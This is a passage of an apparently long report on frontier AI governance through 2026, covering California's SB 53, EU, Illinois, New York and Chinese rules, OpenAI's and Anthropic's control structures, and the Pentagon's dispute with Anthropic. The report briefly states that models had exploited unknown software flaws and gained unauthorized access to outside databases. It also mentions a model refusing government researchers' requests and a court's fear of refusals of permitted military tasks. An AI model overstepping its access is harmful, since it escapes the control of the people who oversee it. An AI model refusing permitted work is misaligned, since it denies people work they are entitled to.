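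One good reason for this approach is that fixed thresholds can go out of date. Anthropic twice had to redefine its own threshold for automating AI research in 2026, and a number that legislators had fixed in 2024 might have been useless by then. Another is that most of the relevant expertise is inside the companies. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report, explains that SB 53 leaves companies to design suitable practices and disclose their evidence, while giving government bodies the means to check what they say. The information can then guide later laws.

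The drawback of legally requiring companies to keep their safety promises is that it encourages them to promise less. A developer can violate a demanding framework in more ways than a vague one, so Anthropic and OpenAI have a reason to keep their separate legal documents modest.

The European Code leaves the same choice to companies, with tighter conditions. A signatory must define measurable tiers of risk based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. It must add a safety margin for errors in its tests, and may proceed only if it finds the risk acceptable. CSET considers it critical that companies define the tiers beforehand, since this prevents them from adjusting their tolerance when a release decision comes up. This may overstate the protection, because a company must confirm its framework at least two weeks before putting a model on the market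 but can still update it later. To guard against convenient changes, the Code requires companies to give the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, an unredacted copy of every update within five business days.

### A protected route for researchers

SB 53 partly fills the gap in whistleblower law that *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* criticized in 2024. In California, an employee responsible for assessing or managing critical risks can now report a "specific and substantial danger" of catastrophe to the attorney general or federal authorities even if the company has broken no law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, update the employee monthly, and share the reports with officers and directors quarterly.

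If an employee shows in court that a protected report contributed to a punishment, the company must prove that it would have taken the same action anyway for legitimate reasons. It must do so by clear and convincing evidence, which is a difficult standard to meet. But California's section protects disclosures to officials and to people inside the company, not to the press. It also covers only employees whose job involves these risks, so an engineer elsewhere in the company would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

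As a result, an executive who overrules the safety staff can no longer be sure that the disagreement will stay inside the company, though none of this lets a researcher stop a release.

### Where Europe, Illinois and New York go further

The European Commission can challenge a company's judgment about risk, as well as its honesty and consistency. The AI Act, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, requires developers to assess and mitigate systemic risks whether or not they signed the Code. If the AI Office evaluates a model and finds "serious and substantiated concern," the Commission can request specific protections. The European Commission's *Article 93*, which gives the Act's text as amended to July 2026, also allows the Commission to request that a company restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A company that refuses a request can face the full fine.

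Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, notes that the duties applied for a year before the Commission gained those powers to investigate, order corrections and impose fines. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2, 2027, and to August 2, 2028 for systems built into regulated products. It kept the August 2026 date for frontier models, and the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) confirms that enforcement began on schedule. The Omnibus also made the AI Office the only supervisor for most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), so the office can supervise both a developer's model and the chatbot that runs on it.

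No European official has to approve a model before launch. Developers must tell the Commission when they know they are training one of the most advanced models, but under the Code the full Model Report is not due until the day the model goes on the market. If the AI Office believes a company is acting in good faith, the company can send a shorter report first and the full one up to 15 business days later, when millions of people may already be using the model. The European Commission (2026) calls technical discussions with companies its "first tool of choice" and says it may use its formal powers where discussions are not enough.

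The AI Office also needs people who can judge a Model Report. In July 2025 the Code's lead drafters wanted the office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff. They noted that Britain's institute had used headhunters and unusually high pay for a government body to recruit from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, although it "does not even have regulation to enforce." Europe had given the AI Office rules to enforce before the office had enough researchers. The Commission now also has an independent panel of 60 AI experts, who can formally alert it that a model poses systemic risk. The Commission then decides whether to act.

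The Code also covers how companies assign responsibility for systemic risk. In one arrangement it recommends, a board committee oversees that risk, and an executive who does not also run research or products is in charge of monitoring it. Jared Kaplan would not easily fit that role, since he was Anthropic's chief scientist when he took charge of its safety policy. Companies may meet the requirement in other ways.

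Illinois goes further than California and New York by requiring someone outside the company to check compliance. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a shift from self-reporting to independent verification, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) confirms that neither of the other states has an equivalent. Under an engrossed version of the bill, published in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the company hires and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and payment cannot depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents and examines whether the senior staff responsible for safety have real power. The company must publish a redacted version of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it.

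An Illinois auditor might therefore discover that a safety officer has authority only on paper, which outsiders could not easily learn from a published framework. But the auditor checks whether the company followed its rules and the law, so a developer with a 90% threshold for Heron could pass.

The advantage of New York's law is that its rules can change without another vote. The final text from the New York State Senate (2026) creates an office in the Department of Financial Services that can add reporting and publication requirements. The law also forbids large developers to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement. The statement mainly lists the company's owners, addresses and contacts, and the text gives no grounds for rejecting a complete one, so the requirement is closer to registration than to licensing. The fine for not filing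 is $1,000 a day plus any unpaid fees.

In May 2026 Andrew Gounardes, the sponsor of the RAISE amendments, introduced a bill that would go much further, requiring the new office to set a minimum standard for frameworks by July 2028 (New York State Senate, 2026).

### China approves services before launch

Under interim measures that took effect in China on August 15, 2023, a company must undergo a security assessment and register with the authorities if it offers a generative AI service that could influence public opinion or mobilize people. In practice, companies wait for clearance from the Cyberspace Administration of China before opening such a service to the public. Baidu waited for clearance before making its chatbot Ernie Bot generally available on August 31, 2023. By the end of 2024, the agency had registered 302 services.

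The government also sets passing scores, which no Western legislature has done for frontier models. Under a technical standard from February 2024, companies had to build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and a model had to give acceptable answers to at least 90% of a sample of 1,000. It also had to refuse at least 95% of the questions it was supposed to refuse, and could refuse no more than 5% of those it was supposed to answer.

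But most of these tests concern speech. The standard covers political content, discrimination, commercial violations and other people's rights, and a chatbot could do well on the tests while being very good at finding software flaws. The interim measures also exempt systems that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public in mainland China. California cannot block a release, but it requires large developers to send regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. China's regulators therefore have more control over a public launch, but their registration process is a poor guide to how a state might judge the dangers that American and European laws address.

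### Washington against the states

Republicans in Congress tried to override state AI laws before most of them existed. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI rules. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. In December Trump issued an executive order in which he sought to limit state laws through Justice Department lawsuits and cuts in federal broadband funding, IAPP reported. A president cannot repeal a state law by order, so the administration still needed a court or Congress to block the laws.

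Hochul signed the RAISE Act within days of the order. When Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law in July 2026, he complained that Congress and the president had been unwilling to pass similar legislation (WTTW News, *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks*, 2026). By then, lawmakers in the three states were openly trying to set a national standard themselves. They estimated that their states made up about 40% of the US AI market (Dougherty, 2026).

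The usual argument for federal pre-emption (national law displacing state law), that companies cannot follow 50 different sets of rules, applies less to these three laws than to AI rules in general. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls them substantially harmonized and says they already form a national standard in practice, since developers release the same models across the country. A company that reports incidents within 72 hours and passes an Illinois audit will have met most of what California requires. A better objection is that voters in the other 47 states had no say in rules that affect the models they use, though they have even less say in a company's framework.

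California and New York can accept a federal system of incident reporting in place of their own if it is at least roughly as strict. The engrossed Illinois bill would also require a federal substitute to include independent audits. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with the federal government.

### The first year of SB 53

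SB 53 has applied since January 2026, but much of the information reported under it is still confidential. Incident reports, summaries of internal risks and whistleblowers' reports are exempt from California's public records law. Starting January 1, 2027, the state's Office of Emergency Services must publish combined, anonymous figures on incidents, and the attorney general must do the same for whistleblowers' reports. Until then, the public cannot tell how many incidents, if any, companies have reported.

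A dispute in February 2026 showed how much depends on who interprets a framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model OpenAI had rated High for cybersecurity. The group argued that, for a model with that rating, OpenAI's framework required safeguards against the model acting contrary to its developer's wishes. OpenAI replied that the framework required them only if the model could also work on its own for long periods, and that it had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex could. It admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

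OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group decides ambiguous cases, so the company was the first to interpret its own legal duty. Only the attorney general can challenge that interpretation in court. A clearer framework would have been easier to enforce, but SB 53 does not penalize a company for writing an unclear one in good faith.

In November 2026, Ziosi and the other Carnegie writers called SB 53 a "critical first step" but listed basic questions that California still had to answer, including which companies the law should cover, how detailed a framework must be and which incident reports deserve attention first. They thought the state needed more capacity to evaluate models and had to make sure it received enough information about serious incidents. They noted that models had already exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorized access to outside databases. Under SB 53, a company might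 not have to report such a break-in if nobody was hurt and the model had not deceived its developer.

California will compete with the companies for people who can do this work. Michael Chen, who co-wrote the report, has since joined the Office of Emergency Services. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who also helped lead the expert study Newsom commissioned after his veto, has gone to Anthropic. Dean Ball, who advised on the Carnegie report and writes Hyperdimensional, is now at OpenAI.

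## 2023 to November 2026: investors, trustees and shareholders gain and share control

California's attorney general can fine a developer under SB 53 but cannot stop a release. In October 2025, a month after Newsom signed the law, the attorney general obtained a written promise from OpenAI that a committee of its own directors could stop a release. He had leverage because a charity controlled OpenAI and the company wanted to reorganize to raise money more easily.

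OpenAI and Anthropic have both tried, in different ways, to take investors' money without giving investors control over safety. Neither arrangement has yet been seriously tested in public.

### How owners can affect a safety decision

Shareholders elect directors, who can dismiss the chief executive, so control over board seats gives indirect control over model releases. Shareholders almost never vote on a release themselves. A larger investment does not always bring more votes, because some classes of shares carry more votes than others.

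Investors can also attach conditions to their money. When SoftBank agreed in March 2025 to lead an investment of up to $40 billion in OpenAI, it disclosed that the total could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year. The condition concerned OpenAI's legal form, which helps determine who can overrule the chief executive.

Both companies are now public benefit corporations under Delaware law, so their directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, uses Twitter as an example in Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*. Even if Twitter's directors had distrusted Elon Musk with a public forum, his offer was so high that refusing it would have breached their duties. Directors of a benefit corporation could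 have weighed their distrust against the price. The law does more to protect directors who choose caution than to force them to choose it. Only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce the duty, so a member of the public who thinks a release is reckless cannot use it to challenge the release.

A company that sells shares to the public must also disclose serious risks. Outsiders learned from such a disclosure in November 2026 that Anthropic considered itself past its threshold for automating AI research. Gadinis thinks pressure to be open with investors could be as powerful as anything in Anthropic's corporate structure.

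### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's board set up the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, within two weeks of Jan Leike's resignation. Altman was one of its first members, so he could help judge releases he had approved himself. He left the committee in September, and Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair.

In October 2024, Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, opened a review of OpenAI's plan to free its business from the nonprofit's oversight. Under Delaware law she represents a charity's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity," according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). After pressure from Jennings and her California counterpart, Rob Bonta, OpenAI changed its plan. The business became a public benefit corporation, and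 the nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of it.

The two attorneys general agreed not to oppose the change in return for 20 concessions. Under the memorandum that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General (2025), the committee belongs to the foundation, not the business. It oversees and reviews OpenAI's safety and security practices for developing and deploying models. A contract must give it "an effective approval right" over the business's actions in this area. It can also require protective measures "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems," even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release.

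The committee can therefore stop a launch without showing that anyone broke a rule. Unlike an Illinois auditor, it can do so because it thinks the tests were too easy, even if the model scored below every threshold in OpenAI's framework, the Safety Advisory Group recommended the launch and Altman approved it.

On safety and security, the directors of the business must consider only OpenAI's mission and must ignore shareholders' financial interests. This is much stricter than a benefit corporation's usual duty to balance the two. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by Nathan Calvin and other critics of the restructuring, considers it the most important concession the states won. In an earlier assessment, it pointed out that the duty covers everything the committee's members do in that role. But someone still has to decide which questions count as safety, and OpenAI has not published the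 contract that defines the committee's approval right. It is therefore unclear whether, for example, selling a model with strong hacking skills to more customers would need the committee's approval or count as ordinary business.

The foundation owns about 26% of the business but controls it through a special class of shares, which gives it the sole power to appoint directors. It can also remove them. In Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025), Robert Bartlett of Stanford Law School called this an unusual position for a minority owner and said the deal envisioned a "pretty active role" for the safety committee. The foundation's board could still surrender the special shares. It must give California 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of control, which gives the attorney general time to go to court but no automatic veto.

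### The committee has delayed models at least twice

When OpenAI announced the deal, Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory," because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Some evidence emerged the following May, when Kolter testified in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He said the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models," and that its questions, or its requests for more data before a final review, had delayed a model on many other occasions. He said nobody had pushed back.

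The committee has therefore used its authority to delay releases, although it is not known to have blocked one permanently. Kolter's testimony, given under oath, is the clearest sign so far that someone outside OpenAI's management can hold up a frontier model. But OpenAI has not said which models the committee delayed, for how long or why. Nobody resisted the delays, so it is still unclear who would prevail if Altman did. The public might never have heard of them without Musk's lawsuit. Musk said he planned to appeal the verdict, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026).

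Kolter's independence is unusual on OpenAI's boards. He is not a director of the business, though he can attend its board meetings and receives the same information as its directors. Until September 2026, every other foundation director sat on both boards. Stokel-Walker reports that the foundation that month appointed Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, to its board, and that he attends the business's board as a non-voting observer. Delaware had required a second foundation-only director within a year of the restructuring, and Christiano's appointment met that requirement weeks before the deadline.

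The foundation also has a large financial interest in the models its committee reviews. Its stake was worth nearly $200 billion in September 2026, so a canceled launch that cut OpenAI's value by 5% would cost the foundation about $10 billion. The committee is not allowed to consider that loss in a safety decision, but its members may find it hard to ignore. Ellen Aprill, a charity tax specialist, told Stokel-Walker that with so many directors on both boards, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

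The committee may also lack the staff to reach its own conclusions. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the foundation employed anyone to help them oversee the business. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the foundation was a "grantmaking organization" and that the business "ensures safety." A committee without its own experts must get most of its evidence from the people it oversees, as OpenAI's directors did before they dismissed Altman.

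### Can a guardian be too independent?

Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School argue that directors who are too free to defy investors can defeat their own purpose. Their main precedent is Ben & Jerry's, according to Gioino (2026) in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*. When Unilever bought the ice cream company in 2000, it accepted a group of independent directors who chose their own successors and could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 the directors announced that they would not renew the license of the company that sold Ben & Jerry's in Israel. Counterboycotts and lawsuits followed, and seven American states sold pension-fund holdings worth almost $1 billion. Unilever then gave the Israeli company permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories it controls, which the directors had tried to prevent.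 Unilever later spun off its ice cream businesses.

Fried sees the same pattern at OpenAI in 2023, when directors who distrusted Altman lost their seats and he returned. He doesn't think the restructuring constrains their successors any better, though he doubts they will do anything drastic soon. He prefers Anthropic's structure because a supermajority of its investors can abolish the trust that elects many of its directors. He expects trustees who know this to steer the company but back down if investors strongly object.

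Fried's argument is persuasive about stability, since trustees who back down will not cause a crisis like OpenAI's. But they might also back down over a truly dangerous model, especially if it could be very profitable, which is when an independent trust would matter most. Other founders have not been eager to adopt such a structure. Sutskever and Murati both started companies after leaving OpenAI, and neither used one.

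### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Amodei wrote most of OpenAI's Charter, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*, but he and his co-founders chose a different structure for Anthropic. In 2023 they created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes as an independent body of five people with no financial interest in the company. A special class of shares let the trustees elect one of Anthropic's five directors at first, and a majority later.

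*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Morley, Berger and Simmerman, 2023), written by three of the lawyers who designed the trust, describes how it works. Anthropic chose the first trustees, who choose their own successors after consulting the company's directors and chief executive. Trustees serve one-year terms, so their colleagues regularly reconsider them. Trustees can request any information reasonably appropriate to their work, but Anthropic may withhold some of it, for example to protect customers' confidentiality.

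After OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, Anthropic's investors and customers asked whether the same could happen there, and its general counsel told them it could not. An Anthropic spokesperson gave one reason in TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*, saying that the trust "could not remove the CEO or President." But the directors the trust elects could vote to do so, like any company's board. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, thought a similar dismissal could happen at Anthropic. She was right that the formal powers allowed it, though the trustees would have to persuade directors to use them.

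The lawyers also let a large enough majority of shareholders change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent, and the required majority would grow over time. In AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a critic complained that Anthropic had never shown that the trust could do anything shareholders disliked. In AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, the same critic, having read the company's corporate charter, still thought that most of the shareholders' power over the trust lay in an agreement Anthropic had not published.

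Fewer of the trustees are now specialists in AI safety. Christiano was an early trustee, long before he joined OpenAI's foundation. By mid-2026, the business ethics professor Ewan Kingston counted only three trustees: global health specialist Neil "Buddy" Shah, national security expert Richard Fontaine, and former US Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke. In October, Christopher Stubbs, a physicist and former dean of science at Harvard, joined them, according to CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*. The four may be excellent judges of how a company behaves, but none is known for research on keeping AI systems under control. If a dispute depended on that research, they would need help from Anthropic's staff or outside experts.

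### The founders gain a majority of votes

Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq stock exchange on November 19, 2026. Amodei owned only about 2% of the company, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*, so ordinary shares would not have kept him and the other founders in control. In its prospectus, the document that describes a company to potential investors, Anthropic set out five classes of shares:

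| Class | Who holds it | What it can vote on |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and other ordinary shareholders | General matters, with 49.9% of the votes between them |
| F | A company controlled by the seven founders | General matters, with 50.1% of the votes in a single share |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | The election and removal of its directors |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Google and Amazon | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote |
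| E | Employees other than the founders | A few special matters |

Class F, T and E shares carry votes but no claim on profits, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains. Each founder who stays at the company has one vote on how to use the Class F share, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. While all seven remain, any four of them can direct more than half the votes at a shareholders' meeting, even if Amodei objects.

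The trust elects three of Anthropic's seven directors on its own. Shareholders elect another three, and in practice the founders decide that vote. The trust nominates the seventh, but the board's nominating committee must consent before anyone can appoint or remove that director. Stokel-Walker counts this seat among four that the trust has power over. The Associated Press, in the article that quotes Gadinis, expects the founders to control the nominating committee. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, sits on it.

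Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to handle nominations. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains that the trust's power over the board makes Anthropic a "controlled company," which is exempt from this rule. The exemption allows a founder to sit on the committee that can block the trust's choice of the seventh director.

### What caution could cost Anthropic

Anthropic warned investors that it might delay or abandon opportunities for the sake of its public purpose. It also wrote that its structure could lead to decisions that conflict with "short, medium or long-term financial interests," according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. These warnings make it harder for shareholders to complain later that a cautious decision surprised them, but they do not commit Anthropic to a safety budget or to holding back any model. In *Anthropic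 Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi concluded that the company was downplaying its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. On thezvi's reading, Anthropic also told investors that it would lose to its rivals unless its AI systems began to improve themselves.

Anthropic's spending commitments to its suppliers may limit its caution more than its shareholders do. It had agreed to spend about $450 billion on cloud computing over seven to ten years, mostly under contracts it cannot cancel. Google is due $111 billion of that and Amazon $110 billion, although neither has general voting rights. The total averages $45 billion to $64 billion a year, most of which Anthropic must pay whether or not it has a new model to sell.

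But Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. That would cover two to three years of the cloud payments if they were spread evenly and the company had no other costs. Anthropic can therefore afford to delay a model for months, but it may not be able to afford a halt lasting years.

### Who could stop a release at Anthropic?

Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve ordinary releases, but the prospectus is less clear about who has the final say on a dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law program at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker he had seen no explicit requirement to defer to the board. The board has a safety and risk committee made up of Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official. Anthropic is not known to have given this committee the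 kind of halting power that OpenAI's committee has.

If Amodei and the officer approve a model that the trustees consider too dangerous, the trustees cannot stop the launch themselves, but they can ask for the evidence and take their concerns to the directors. If the three directors elected solely by the trust want to stop the launch, they need a fourth vote. The three directors elected with the founders' votes would probably support Amodei, so the seventh director would decide. With the seventh director's vote, the board could tell Amodei to wait or even dismiss him. The trustees could replace their own three directors with bolder ones, but they could not replace the seventh without the nominating committee's consent.

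The founders might still overturn the board's decision. They cannot outvote the trust when it elects its own directors, but thezvi reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. Employees hold special votes on such matters, almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity. Anthropic's employees could therefore vote as well as threaten to leave, the threat OpenAI's employees used to win in 2023. When Fried wrote about investors' power to abolish the trust, the founders' special share was not yet public. If thezvi is right, that power now lies largely with people inside the company.

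Ordinary shareholders could do little to win a dispute like this. If they all voted to stop a launch the founders wanted, or to force one the founders opposed, they would lose by 49.9% to 50.1%. They could sell their shares, however, and a falling price would hurt founders and employees too.

The founders' special share will expire when most of them have left, and thezvi expects the trust to run the company from then on. Directors will serve staggered three-year terms, which makes it harder for a hostile buyer to replace the whole board at once.

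On paper, OpenAI's safety committee can stop a launch, and the memorandum gives neither Altman nor investors a way to overrule it. The foundation's board could reduce the committee's authority, but it would have to tell California's attorney general before any material change.

### Little evidence that investors have changed a safety decision

No investor is known to have forced a company to release or withhold a frontier model. Investors showed their power most clearly in November 2023, when Microsoft and others helped Altman return to OpenAI, but that dispute was about who should run the company. SoftBank's condition gave OpenAI a reason to restructure, but two state officials had more influence over how the restructuring affected the safety committee.

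Some of investors' influence would leave no trace. A chief executive who needs another $40 billion might avoid a costly delay without being asked. Investors' influence could be more visible when OpenAI sells shares to the public, which it reportedly plans to do in 2027 or sooner. Fried said that if OpenAI's structure put investors off, he would not be surprised if the company asked the attorneys general to modify their agreement with it. If the officials then weakened the safety committee, investors would have indirectly changed who can stop a model.

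Shareholder proposals have a poor record at companies where founders control the votes. At Meta, activists tried for years to raise children's safety at annual meetings, but the company resisted. In August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve child-safety concerns, The Straits Times reported. Anthropic's founders have a similar majority in general shareholder votes but, unlike Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, cannot use it to elect most of the board.

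## February to August 2026: the US government restricts the release of models

In June 2026, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw a model, something investors have never publicly done. Four months earlier, it had punished the company for insisting on limits that officials considered too strict.

### The Pentagon demands "all lawful uses"

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the military prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without human involvement. In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses." Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two. These facts come from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's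 *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin decided one of the two lawsuits that followed.

The restrictions existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude to do and had no technical means of enforcing the restrictions. The Pentagon had not previously treated them as a danger. While they were in force, it gave Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million and, after 18 months of vetting, a top-secret clearance.

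Anthropic's case for the restrictions was partly technical. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, wrote that fully autonomous weapons might one day be critical to national defense, but that current AI systems were not reliable enough to run them. His objection to surveillance was mainly about values and the law. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and a contract that allowed every lawful use would let it use AI to combine those records into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

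Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the military had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, DW reported. If he was right, the two sides disagreed less about the military's plans than about who could change them. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth described the dispute that way when he met Amodei on February 24. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said the Pentagon had other suppliers, who "would never hold any veto power" over it.

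Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, he would label the company a "supply chain risk" and cut it off from the government, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei called the threats contradictory, because one implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the other that Claude was essential to it.

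Hegseth had a reasonable point about authority, since military commanders answer to an elected president and Amodei does not. But a company that knows how its product fails can also reasonably refuse to sell it for a use it thinks unsafe. Amodei offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, which would have let the military choose its tools without requiring Anthropic to change its terms.

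### Two courts disagree about the label

More than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the label and barred every military contractor from any commercial activity with Anthropic. Within hours, OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026).

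On March 3, Hegseth made the designation official under two laws that let the Pentagon keep risky suppliers out of its systems. His department based it on a four-page memo by Emil Michael, an under secretary, who argued that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a war. The next morning, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts. In March, Judge Lin in California temporarily blocked the measures challenged in her court, and on August 27 she ruled against the government. She found that officials had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a chance to respond. She also found that Anthropic did not meet the definition in the law at issue in her case, which concerns an adversary who might sabotage or subvert a national security system. That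 law let Hegseth exclude a supplier from certain sensitive systems, but did not let him forbid contractors from doing unrelated business with that supplier. Lin said the Pentagon remained free to choose another AI company.

Her ruling relied partly on technical evidence from Anthropic, which showed that it could not reach, alter or shut down a model after delivering it. Any new version would be a separate model, which the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers would test before using. Government lawyers argued in July that AI models are too vast and opaque to evaluate like ordinary hardware. This concern is reasonable, but it applies to every supplier, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other model of its kind.

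The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on September 25 under the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the risk under this law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it," according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse tasks that the military considered necessary and allowed by the contract.

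The law firm Steptoe explains in *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) that the appeals court did not dispute Lin's finding that Anthropic had no bad motive, but decided that the 2018 law does not require one. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought the law does require a bad motive.

The courts also read the same incidents differently. Steptoe lists two that the appeals court relied on: Claude had refused to answer researchers at a government agency, and Anthropic had asserted that a potential military operation would break its terms. Lin found that the agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, had been using the ordinary commercial version, and that Anthropic had promptly worked to fix the problem. She also found that an Anthropic executive had raised a question about the operation with a contractor, that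 nobody had shown what the concern was, and that Amodei had told the Pentagon the company had no objection. Her account is more detailed and makes the incidents look minor. But the appeals court asked only whether the Pentagon's fear was reasonable, which is a much easier test for the government to pass.

As a result, the Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in Pentagon work, while other agencies may still buy it. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favored the executive.

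The ruling could affect other companies' safeguards. Katsas cited the restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude as support for the Pentagon's fear, but every leading developer trains its models to refuse some requests. According to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, seventeen former national security officials warned the court that no company could keep a promise to develop AI safely if any safeguard the Pentagon disliked could bring this label. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the government in court, answers in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a supplier able to withhold or alter vital technology creates a risk even if it does not intend sabotage. That is true of future models, which Anthropic could decline to supply, but less convincing for a model already running on the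 Pentagon's computers.

### Anthropic holds back Mythos Preview

On April 7, with the lawsuits under way, Anthropic announced that it would not release its newest model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public. It gave access only to selected organizations, through a program called Project Glasswing, so they could find and fix flaws in their software before attackers had similar tools. Willison (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* that the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

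OpenAI had used a similar argument to hold back GPT-2 in 2019, but it could only describe misuse that might happen, while Anthropic had a list of real flaws. No law or official had required Anthropic to wait. Nothing suggests that its researchers and executives disagreed.

Withholding the model meant Anthropic also had to decide whom to protect first. Amazon, which offered Mythos Preview through its cloud service, put approved organizations on a list and gave priority to companies and open-source programmers whose software affects hundreds of millions of people, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026). That is a sensible way to limit the damage from an attack, but a small hospital that wrote its own software would have had to wait, with no public body to appeal to.

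The government wanted to use the model. Anthropic briefed senior officials before giving anyone outside the company access, and later gave it to government partners. Lin cited news reports that the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency within the Pentagon, had begun to deploy Mythos. She saw this as evidence that officials did not really believe Anthropic would sabotage its software.

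### Executive Order 14409, clause by clause

Mythos gave officials a practical problem because a private company had built a powerful hacking tool and was deciding alone who could have it. On June 2 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Anthropic says it had worked closely with the government for weeks on the approach behind the order, so at least one developer helped shape the process that would apply to its own models.

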